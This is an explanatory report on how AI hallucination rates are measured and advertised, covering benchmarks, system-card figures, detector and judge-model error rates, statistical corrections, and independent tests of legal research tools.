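The leading models of late 2026 show the same reversal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Its net score is 46, which implies that it gets about 22 percent of questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 69 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, implying that it gets about 59 percent of questions right and about 5 percent wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has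 the second-highest net score, 48. Net scores have risen quickly since November 2025, when the best was 4.8 and only three of 36 models scored above zero.

A pharmacist who wants a quick answer would probably be safer with Gemini 4 Carbon, but a researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1 because it answers more questions correctly.

A model of little use can also have a low hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. It abstained or gave a partial answer on nearly every question it did not get right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth at launch.

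An upgrade can raise both a model's accuracy and the number of false statements it makes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4 percent for Fable 5 to 67.2 percent for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. For every 1,000 questions, the new version gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5 and had a slightly lower net score. A vendor that switched from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could truthfully advertise higher accuracy on this test, even if its customers received more false answers.

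### Health conversations scored by rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric that assigns points to things a response should or should not contain. A language model checks the response against each item in the rubric. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

A response with a factual error can outscore an accurate one on HealthBench. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for advising against driving, but deducts 8 for a wrong dose of aspirin. A response that gives both pieces of advice and the wrong dose earns 7 of 15 points, or 47 percent. A response that only advises against driving earns 5 points, or 33 percent, although everything in it is true. This ranking may be right, since the first response is more likely to save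 the user's life. But it means a HealthBench score is not an error rate, and a vendor with a score of 60 percent cannot say that its product gives correct medical information 60 percent of the time.

Even a developer's own scores can be wrong. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and revised the model's HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the test. A vendor that had copied the original scores into a brochure would have had to correct the brochure.

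### What laboratories report in system cards

OpenAI measured factual errors in real ChatGPT conversations for its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. A grading model with web access listed the claims in each response and checked them for major and minor errors. To test the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it on 75 percent. Staff who reviewed the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That eases the concern about missed errors, but disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the reported error rate of 4.5 percent.

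By December, OpenAI was reporting very different figures for the same model. According to AIgazine, the evaluation in the GPT-5.2 card used thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations and was again graded by an AI that could search the web.

| Card and model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025, GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
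| December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim fell by three quarters between the two cards, while its error rate per response rose by half. Changes in the prompts, grader, search settings or model version could each have contributed. A vendor that compared GPT-5.2's 0.8 percent with GPT-5's original 4.5 percent would report an 82 percent improvement, but the improvement was 27 percent when both models were measured on the same test.

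OpenAI's August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 cannot be added to this table because they measure improvement on deliberately difficult prompts. The GPT-6 Astra card says, in its discussion of safety tests, that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because graders and datasets change.

Anthropic instead tested models on three sets of factual questions without search, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of its April 2026 system card. The main result was the share of answers that were correct minus the share that were incorrect. This method makes models easier to compare than OpenAI's does, but it is further from how people use a product with search. OpenAI's conversations are more realistic, though they come from ChatGPT users, who may ask very different questions than a hospital's staff would.

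### From a score to a claim about a product

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. It can then score well without being any better on a customer's questions. SimpleQA Verified is public, so developers must take care to keep it out of their training data. One way to detect contamination is to keep some questions private and compare scores on the two sets. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models and found that net scores on its public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated. The models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions on average, so publication does not seem to have inflated their scores. NIST now runs a program that tests models on hidden data, although it is starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

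Benchmark designers also prefer hard questions, because a question every model gets right does not show which model is better. When several SimpleQA questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, if there was one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar filter on questions that reflect the interests of real users. The resulting error rates probably exaggerate how often models get everyday questions wrong. Such filtering also disadvantages the models used for it, because it selects questions they happened to miss.

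As models improve, a benchmark can become saturated: the best models all score too high to be told apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay difficult for years were saturated within months. Designers respond by changing the test. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions in October 2026, most models' net scores fell, though Fable 5.1's rose from 43 to 46. A vendor that compares this year's score with last year's should first check that the test is the same.

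Search can change both the scores and the gaps between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these results from the FACTS tests for leading models of late 2025:

| Model | Answering from a document | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

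Gemini 3 Pro led Claude 4.5 Opus by 46 percentage points without search and by 11 with search. The two tests use different questions, so search may not explain the whole change. Still, a vendor whose product searches the web would badly misjudge how these models compare if it looked only at the scores without search.

A benchmark score may reflect answers from more than one model. When Fable's safety filters flag a request, Anthropic's default settings sometimes send it to another Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included these substitute answers in Fable 5's scores, and that the testing company Vals AI published one set of scores with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions, so a medical vendor should find out which set matches its own configuration.

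### Whether the test measures reliability

Factual reliability is what social scientists call a construct, something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define, test and score what they measure.

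The paper distinguishes several kinds of validity that a law firm could use to judge a benchmark. Face validity is whether the test looks like the work, which a set of questions about Colombian towns lacks as a test of legal research. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the work, so a test that never checks citations lacks it because it cannot detect misgrounding, however many questions it has.

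Scores should also agree with those from other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and not simply track something else (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two properties as the core of construct validity. AA-Omniscience does fairly well on discriminant validity. Jackson and colleagues found that some models that scored high on general ability, such as MiniMax M2, had poor net scores, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better than its general ability would suggest. The FACTS results are less encouraging about convergent validity. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro when answering from a document but 21 points behind when answering without search. "Factuality" seems to cover several abilities, so a vendor should cite a test of the one its product depends on.

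Criterion validity matters most to a buyer. It is whether scores correspond to an outcome outside the test, such as the number of errors lawyers find in a product's answers. High benchmark scores do not guarantee good performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Those tasks test much more than factual accuracy, but a vendor that relies on a factuality score also needs to show that the score corresponds to accuracy in actual use.

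NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft in January 2026 for technical staff who test AI systems. The draft covers defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. Vendors would do well to follow that order, because a company that starts with the results can choose the benchmark on which its model did best. NIST also acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. In August, the US standards institute ANSI (2026) announced another NIST draft, which helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

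### Wording that a benchmark result supports

Suppose a vendor's legal research assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1, and the vendor's only evidence is the AA-Omniscience result. It cannot advertise the assistant as "68 percent accurate", because nobody tested the assistant. It could write:

"Our assistant uses Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience v1.1 benchmark in fall 2026, that model answered 68 percent of difficult factual questions correctly and about 22 percent incorrectly. It ran at maximum effort, without search or documents, and with Anthropic's default fallback to other models. We have not measured how often our assistant makes errors in legal research."

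Marketing may want to cut the last sentence, but without it many lawyers would assume the 68 percent applies to the assistant.

A vendor that runs a benchmark on its deployed product can make claims only about how the product performed on the benchmark's questions. For example, it could say, "On November 10, 2026, version 4.2 of our assistant, with search on, answered 870 of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions correctly and 60 incorrectly, and declined to answer 70." To add that the assistant is more accurate than a competitor's on this benchmark, the vendor would have to test both products under the same conditions and find a difference too large to attribute to chance.

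## Automated detectors and graders, and their own error rates

A benchmark covers a fixed set of questions, while a hospital's software may write thousands of summaries a week. To check output at that volume, vendors use detectors, software that flags outputs as probably false or unsupported. (Workado's detector looked for machine-written text, not factual errors.) A vendor can use a detector as a filter, withholding flagged outputs, or as a grader, reporting the flagged share as the product's error rate. Detectors make mistakes, and when a product's errors are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real errors.

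### What a flag is worth

Suppose a product has summarized 10,000 patient records, and 200 of the summaries (2 percent) contain an error. The vendor's detector flags 70 percent of the wrong summaries (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95 percent of the correct ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
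| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 6.3 percent of the summaries, but only 140 of its 630 flags, about 22 percent, are correct. It misses 60 errors among the 9,370 summaries it does not flag, a rate of about 0.64 percent. It can filter out most of the errors if the hospital's staff can review 630 summaries to find the 140 bad ones. It is a poor grader because the share of summaries it flags is about three times the true error rate of 2 percent. The vendor could truthfully call the detector 94.5 percent accurate, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate.

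Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common errors are. If 30 percent of the summaries were wrong, the same detector's precision would be 86 percent. Researchers usually test detectors on collections with many errors, so a vendor that quotes a published precision figure is probably overstating the precision its customers will see.

### Checking each statement against a source

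The most direct method is to compare the output with the document it should be based on. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a model to split an answer into separate claims. The detector compares each claim with short, overlapping passages of the source, then with the whole source, and labels the claim supported, contradicted or baseless. It flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

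In their example, a company's policy offers a 14-day free trial, which new users who verify their identity can extend once by seven days. A chatbot answers that the policy applies to all users, that verification is not required, that the trial lasts 14 days, that verified new users can get one seven-day extension, and that the trial includes priority email support. The first two claims contradict the policy, and the last has no basis in it. Three sentences in the policy support the claim about the extension, but only when read together, so the detector misses the support when it checks short passages and finds it when it checks the whole document.

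On 408 answers, this detector had a sensitivity of 72 percent and a precision of 85 percent. Like Vectara's test, it would miss omissions and errors copied from the source.

Testing a detector requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and people miss errors too. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of model responses with errors marked by human annotators. Yu and colleagues report that the original annotators marked 86 hallucinated passages in 408 of those responses, while a later review marked 865. Testing a detector against the original labels therefore penalizes it for some errors it correctly found.

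### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this into a detector. They ask a model the same question ten times and group answers that mean the same thing, so that "5 mg daily" and "a daily dose of 5 mg" count as one. If a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of the answers falls in group *k*, the semantic entropy is:

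−Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>

If all ten answers give a patient's warfarin dose as 5 mg, the entropy is zero. If five give 5 mg, three give 10 mg and two give 2.5 mg, the entropy is 1.03. The detector flags answers when the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detection method semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

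Models often repeat the same wrong answer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested detectors at the bank BNY on seven sets of questions. When a model got a question wrong, its repeated answers all had the same meaning in 39 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the set. The highest share was on a set of financial summaries. On GPT-5.4's answers, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62. The two studies grouped answers differently and used mostly different questions, so the newer model may not fully explain the difference in results.

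*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests why some errors are so consistent. The 2025 paper separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from errors that do not. At one threshold, comparing five answers had a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 93 percent for errors that did not draw on this knowledge, but only 60 and 68 percent for errors that did.

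### Reading the model's token probabilities

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. A detector can use these probabilities without asking the model the question again. For example, when the model writes "5 mg", the detector flags the dose if the model gave "5" a probability of 40 percent and "10" a probability of 35 percent, but not if it gave "5" 98 percent.

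*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) tested five such methods on 20,751 claims from four small open models' answers to factual questions. The best method, CCP, had an AUROC of 0.77. It caught 48 percent of false claims at a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of true ones, but only 23.5 percent at a stricter threshold where 80 percent of its flags were right. CCP also took longer to run than the models took to write their answers. The simplest methods added about 0.5 percent to the running time and did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.74.

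A detector with that 48 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would catch 96 of the 200 wrong summaries among the 10,000 patient summaries and wrongly flag 980 correct ones. Real summaries might be harder to check than the claims in MUCH. Two GPT models labeled those claims, and Dentan and colleagues dropped every answer on which the models disagreed, which removed about 39 percent of the claims, including many ambiguous ones.

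Vendors that buy access to a model may not see enough of its token probabilities to use the better methods. Pawar and colleagues asked for the five most likely tokens at each step, but GPT-5.4's interface returned only one. Low probability is also only a sign of uncertainty, and a model can be confident when it is wrong.

### Using another model as judge

A vendor can also give a second model the source and the answer, and ask whether the source supports everything in the answer. This approach compares well with specialized detectors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that had an F1 score (here the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 99.6 percent on errors that researchers had told a model to produce. On errors that models made naturally, its score was 66 to 69 percent, and an ordinary judge model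 was competitive with it. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that trained detectors did much worse on kinds of text they had not trained on, while models prompted to reason about the text were more consistent. A vendor that tests its detector on planted errors can therefore get a high score that is little evidence of how well the detector catches real ones.

AI judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another on some questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had physicians choose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, such as a new diagnosis. Ten models and seven physicians then voted separately on whether AI-written discharge summaries included each fact. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On summaries from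 one system, the models' majority had a kappa of 0.81 with the physicians' majority, while a single physician averaged 0.67 with the other six. On summaries from a second system, the models' lead over a single physician was only 0.02.

This is good evidence that a panel of models can spot when facts a physician has already listed are missing. It is weaker evidence about invented findings, because the comparison with physicians covered only whether the listed facts were present. Agreement was lower (a kappa of 0.65) in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), where six medical experts checked a single judge's grading of open-ended exam answers. That judge relied more on overlap with the reference answer's wording and often missed errors of context.

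High agreement with human raters can also hide a judge's tendency to make one kind of error more than the other. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88 percent of a model's answers to legal questions. The judge caught 97 percent of the wrong answers, but it also rejected 15 percent of the correct ones, often for being too vague. It therefore reported an error rate of 37.9 percent, compared with the human raters' 28 percent. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would report an error rate of nearly 17 percent for the patient summaries, although only 2 percent of them are wrong.

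### Why a judge may share the product's mistakes

If the product's model and the judge both learned the same false fact, the judge will mark that error as correct. This is especially likely when both models come from the same company, because they often share training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Giving the judge the source document should help, but both models may still misread the same passage.

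A judge from another company can still make the same mistakes as the vendor's product. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the paper's measure, they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with smaller open models than with each other. Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier models made the majority vote somewhat more accurate in both of the paper's tests, though in one test the original three judges did better on their own. A vendor needs human-checked examples to find out how many errors its own product and judge share.

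### What "zero hallucination" means in one evaluation

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), who work at the enterprise AI company FlowX.AI, accept that every model can hallucinate but argue that a system with six layers of protection can contain the problem. Such a system answers from approved documents, limits what the model can do, checks outputs, abstains when support is weak, records every step and monitors quality over time. They conclude that with these layers, "a hallucination cannot reach the user unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected."

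Their evaluation does not show this. It tests two kinds of check in a simplified version of the system, on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, 35 percent of which contained a hallucination. The first check uses fixed rules to look for the response's details in the source, so it would catch an invoice total of €1,234.56 miscopied as €1,243.56. It flagged 84 percent of the hallucinated responses, but only 41.5 percent of its flags were right, which implies a specificity of about 36 percent. On the patient summaries, a detector with those rates would flag about 6,400 of the 10,000 to find 168 of the 200 wrong ones. The true specificity is probably somewhat higher, because RAGTruth is missing some labels.

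The check worked best on text written from structured records, where it caught 95 percent of hallucinated responses. On summaries of ordinary text it caught less than half. When the researchers simulated abstention by withholding the worst-scoring half of all responses, 24 percent of the rest still contained a hallucination.

The second check, a judge model, did much better than the rules, with an AUROC of about 0.85 using either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 0.64. Averaging the two checks' scores worked slightly worse than using the judge alone.

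The paper argues for layers because an error must get past all of them, so the share that escapes is the product of the shares that each layer misses. Two independent detectors that each miss 30 percent of errors would together miss 9 percent, or 18 of the 200 wrong summaries. If they miss the same errors, they let through 60, as many as one detector alone would. The paper calls the product a bound on the escape rate, but that holds only if the layers don't tend to miss the same errors. The paper itself acknowledges that a judge shares some of the generating model's biases.

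Răduță and colleagues acknowledge most of this, saying that they tested only two layers and that some hallucinations will still get through. Their example of an insurer that cuts its hallucination rate from 28 to 8 percent is hypothetical and still falls short of zero. "Zero hallucination" is their goal for the system, and a vendor could not use this evaluation to support it as a performance claim.

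### Recovering the error rate from the flagged rate

A vendor that knows its detector's sensitivity and specificity can correct for its mistakes. Let *r* be the true error rate and *f* the flagged rate. Flags come from wrong outputs that the detector catches and correct outputs that it flags by mistake:

*f* = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in *r* gives:

*f* = *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

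Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (*f* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the patient summaries, this is (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.013 ÷ 0.65, or 2 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

The formula is fragile when errors are rare. Suppose the detector's specificity is really 95 percent but the vendor gets it slightly wrong:

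| Specificity the vendor assumes | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 96% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 94% | 0.5% |
| 93% | −1.1% |

Misjudging the detector's specificity by one percentage point can make the product look four times as good as it is. Misjudging its sensitivity by ten points in either direction would only move the estimated error rate to 1.7 or 2.4 percent. Specificity matters more because 98 percent of the summaries are correct, so a small change in the false alarm rate adds or removes many flags.

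People would have to check about 1,800 correct summaries to measure a detector's specificity of 95 percent to within one point. They could estimate the error rate more precisely by counting the errors in a random sample of about that size than by using the sample to correct the detector's flagged rate. If they found 37 errors in 1,860 summaries, the direct count would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.7 percent. Correcting the flagged rate with the same sample would give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.6 percent, however many summaries the detector had graded.

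*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The study estimated the model's specificity from 94 pairs, of which it got 91 right, implying a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent. It then set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model marked fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs as similar. With only 94 pairs, the false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent, a range far too wide for estimating an error rate of 2 percent.

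Vendors also can't safely reuse a detector's error rates from another product. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, evaluated a judge that graded biology answers. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the quantity the formula divides by, was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Using one model's figures for both could lead a vendor to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. A vendor that replaces the model in its product therefore has to measure its detector's error rates again.

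### Combining human and machine grading

Human checks of a random sample give an unbiased but imprecise error rate, while a detector can grade everything but gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference uses the detector only to adjust the human result. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023. In a refined version that Fiedler tested, the estimate is:

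error rate in the human-checked sample + λ × (flagged rate in the unchecked outputs − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the detector's flags track real errors. Suppose physicians check 1,000 randomly chosen summaries and find errors in 25, or 2.5 percent. The detector flags 7.3 percent of those summaries, but 6.3 percent of another 10,000 that nobody checked. By chance, the checked sample contained a larger share of flagged summaries, so it probably contained a larger share of errors too. For this detector, the best λ is about 0.2, and the adjusted estimate of the error rate is 2.5 + 0.2 × (6.3 − 7.3) = 2.3 percent.

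The detector's bias cancels out because it affects both flagged rates equally, and the vendor doesn't need to know the specificity. But a weak detector adds little precision. In this example, it makes 1,000 human checks about as informative as 1,150 without it. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* would help much more, because it was better at catching errors and 28 percent of the answers were wrong. With enough machine-graded answers, each human check would be more informative than two checks without the judge.

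The vendor must draw the human-checked sample at random from the same product and period as the rest, and fix the sample size in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand, so a vendor cannot keep checking summaries until the interval falls below the figure it wants to advertise.

### Before saying "our system catches hallucinations"

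Many buyers would take this sentence to mean that the system catches nearly all hallucinations. A vendor should not use it without disclosing:

- what counts as a hallucination, and whether the detector checks outputs against a source or only looks for signs of uncertainty;
- the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold customers will use, with the number of outputs behind each;
- who decided which outputs were wrong, and whether they also checked outputs that the detector had not flagged;
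- whether the errors in the test came from the deployed product or were planted;
- which model acts as judge, if any, and whether it is related to the product's model;
- the error rate among outputs that pass the filter;
- what happens to an output after the detector flags it.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed every one because its developers had never connected it to the judge's quality scores.

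For the detector in the example, the vendor could write:

"Physicians checked 10,000 summaries from version 4.2 against the patients' records and found 200 with a false or unsupported statement. Our filter flagged 140 of those 200 (70 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 63 to 76), along with 490 correct summaries. About 1 in 156 of the summaries that passed the filter contained an error. A nurse reviews every flagged summary. The filter does not check for omissions or for mistakes in the record itself."

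## Independent tests of legal research products

A vendor that tests its own product chooses the questions, the grader and the results it publishes. Outsiders have less reason to favor the product, so buyers tend to trust their tests more. Since 2024, academics and testing companies have examined several legal research products. Their results are strong evidence against claims of perfection, but much weaker evidence of how often a product now on sale makes errors.

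### The first test of the vendors' claims

In early 2024, several companies were telling lawyers that retrieval had largely solved hallucination. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts." Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, wrote, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw." LexisNexis was still promising hallucination-free linked citations. None of them had published evidence, so Magesh and colleagues, of Stanford and Yale, ran the first preregistered test of such products. They filed their questions publicly in March 2024, before running all but one of them, so they could not pick the questions the products got wrong.

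| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from bar exam preparation |
| Differences between courts or over time | 70 | Whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premises | 22 | A request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion |

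The researchers pasted all 202 questions by hand into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The Westlaw tool searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions without any search.

Misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, and refusals counted as incomplete. A partly correct answer with no false statements counted as correct. Three people graded the answers, and a fourth independently regraded a random sample of 48. The fourth grader agreed with the others on 41 of them (a kappa of 0.77), which is good agreement for legal work but still leaves disagreement on about one answer in seven.

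| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |
| Average length in words, excluding refusals | 219 | 350 | 175 |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it left questions unanswered. Direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than those from GPT-4. Westlaw's hallucination rate was about twice that of Lexis+ AI. Its longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake, but they were only 60 percent longer than those of Lexis+ AI.

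A quick check that the cited case existed would have missed many of the errors. Westlaw's product cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about loan collateral that was the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the decision that overturned it. Westlaw's product also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law, which would hide the sources of the statements most likely to be false.

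Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20 percent of those from Westlaw, where the model more often had relevant documents and misread them. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose, and they say that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed. A few clear failures are enough to show that it had not, however unusual the questions. The rates are imprecise even for questions of this kind. With 202 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 to 23 percent for Lexis+ AI and 27 to 40 percent for Westlaw. Even a perfect score would have supported only a claim of fewer than 1.5 errors per 100 answers.

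### The vendors' replies

The May 2024 version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Critics called this unfair to Thomson Reuters, according to the legal technology news site LawNext. One of the study's published examples was a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had dissented. Greg Lambert, who works at the law firm Jackson Walker, put the question to the Westlaw product and got a correct answer. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching primary law.

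The criticism was reasonable, but the company had prevented the fairer comparison by not giving the researchers access to the Westlaw product. It then gave them access, and they added the product to the study. The Westlaw product gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

The study quoted Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, as saying that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero." As LawNext pointed out, he was talking about the Westlaw product, and his next sentence was about made-up cases and statutes. The 33 percent figure doesn't show whether he was right, because it combines invented law with real cases that the product described incorrectly.

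Dahn responded to the expanded study by writing that internal testing showed "an accuracy rate of approximately 90% based on how our customers use it." Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared his figure with Stanford's 42 percent. On the company's site, Legal Current, he suggested that the researchers had asked types of questions customers rarely or never ask. That may not account for a gap this large, since Magesh and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on general research questions. Lawyers cannot check the company's figure because the vendors did not release their internal data, a complaint that a blog quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also made about both companies.

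LexisNexis also said its own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination," and he stressed the word "linked" in the company's promise. He said that if Lexis+ AI shows a citation without a link, the company could not validate it against its own data.

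Magesh and colleagues object that if a vendor's promise covers only links, its product could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes grading whether the cited authority supports the statement for the relevant jurisdiction, date and kind of proceeding, because that is what lawyers rely on.

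LexisNexis used the researchers' definitions when they favored its product. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' product. This was true of Ask Practical Law AI, but Lexis+ AI's rate was about one and a half times that of the Westlaw product Stanford tested later.

### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

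Vendors have since become more careful in their claims. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived copies of vendors' web pages with later ones. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of its 2024 post about its linked citations and removed the opening paragraph, which repeated the original promise. The old wording remains in the page's web address and in the Australian version of the post. When LexisNexis introduced its assistant Protégé in January 2025, it talked about reducing hallucinations.

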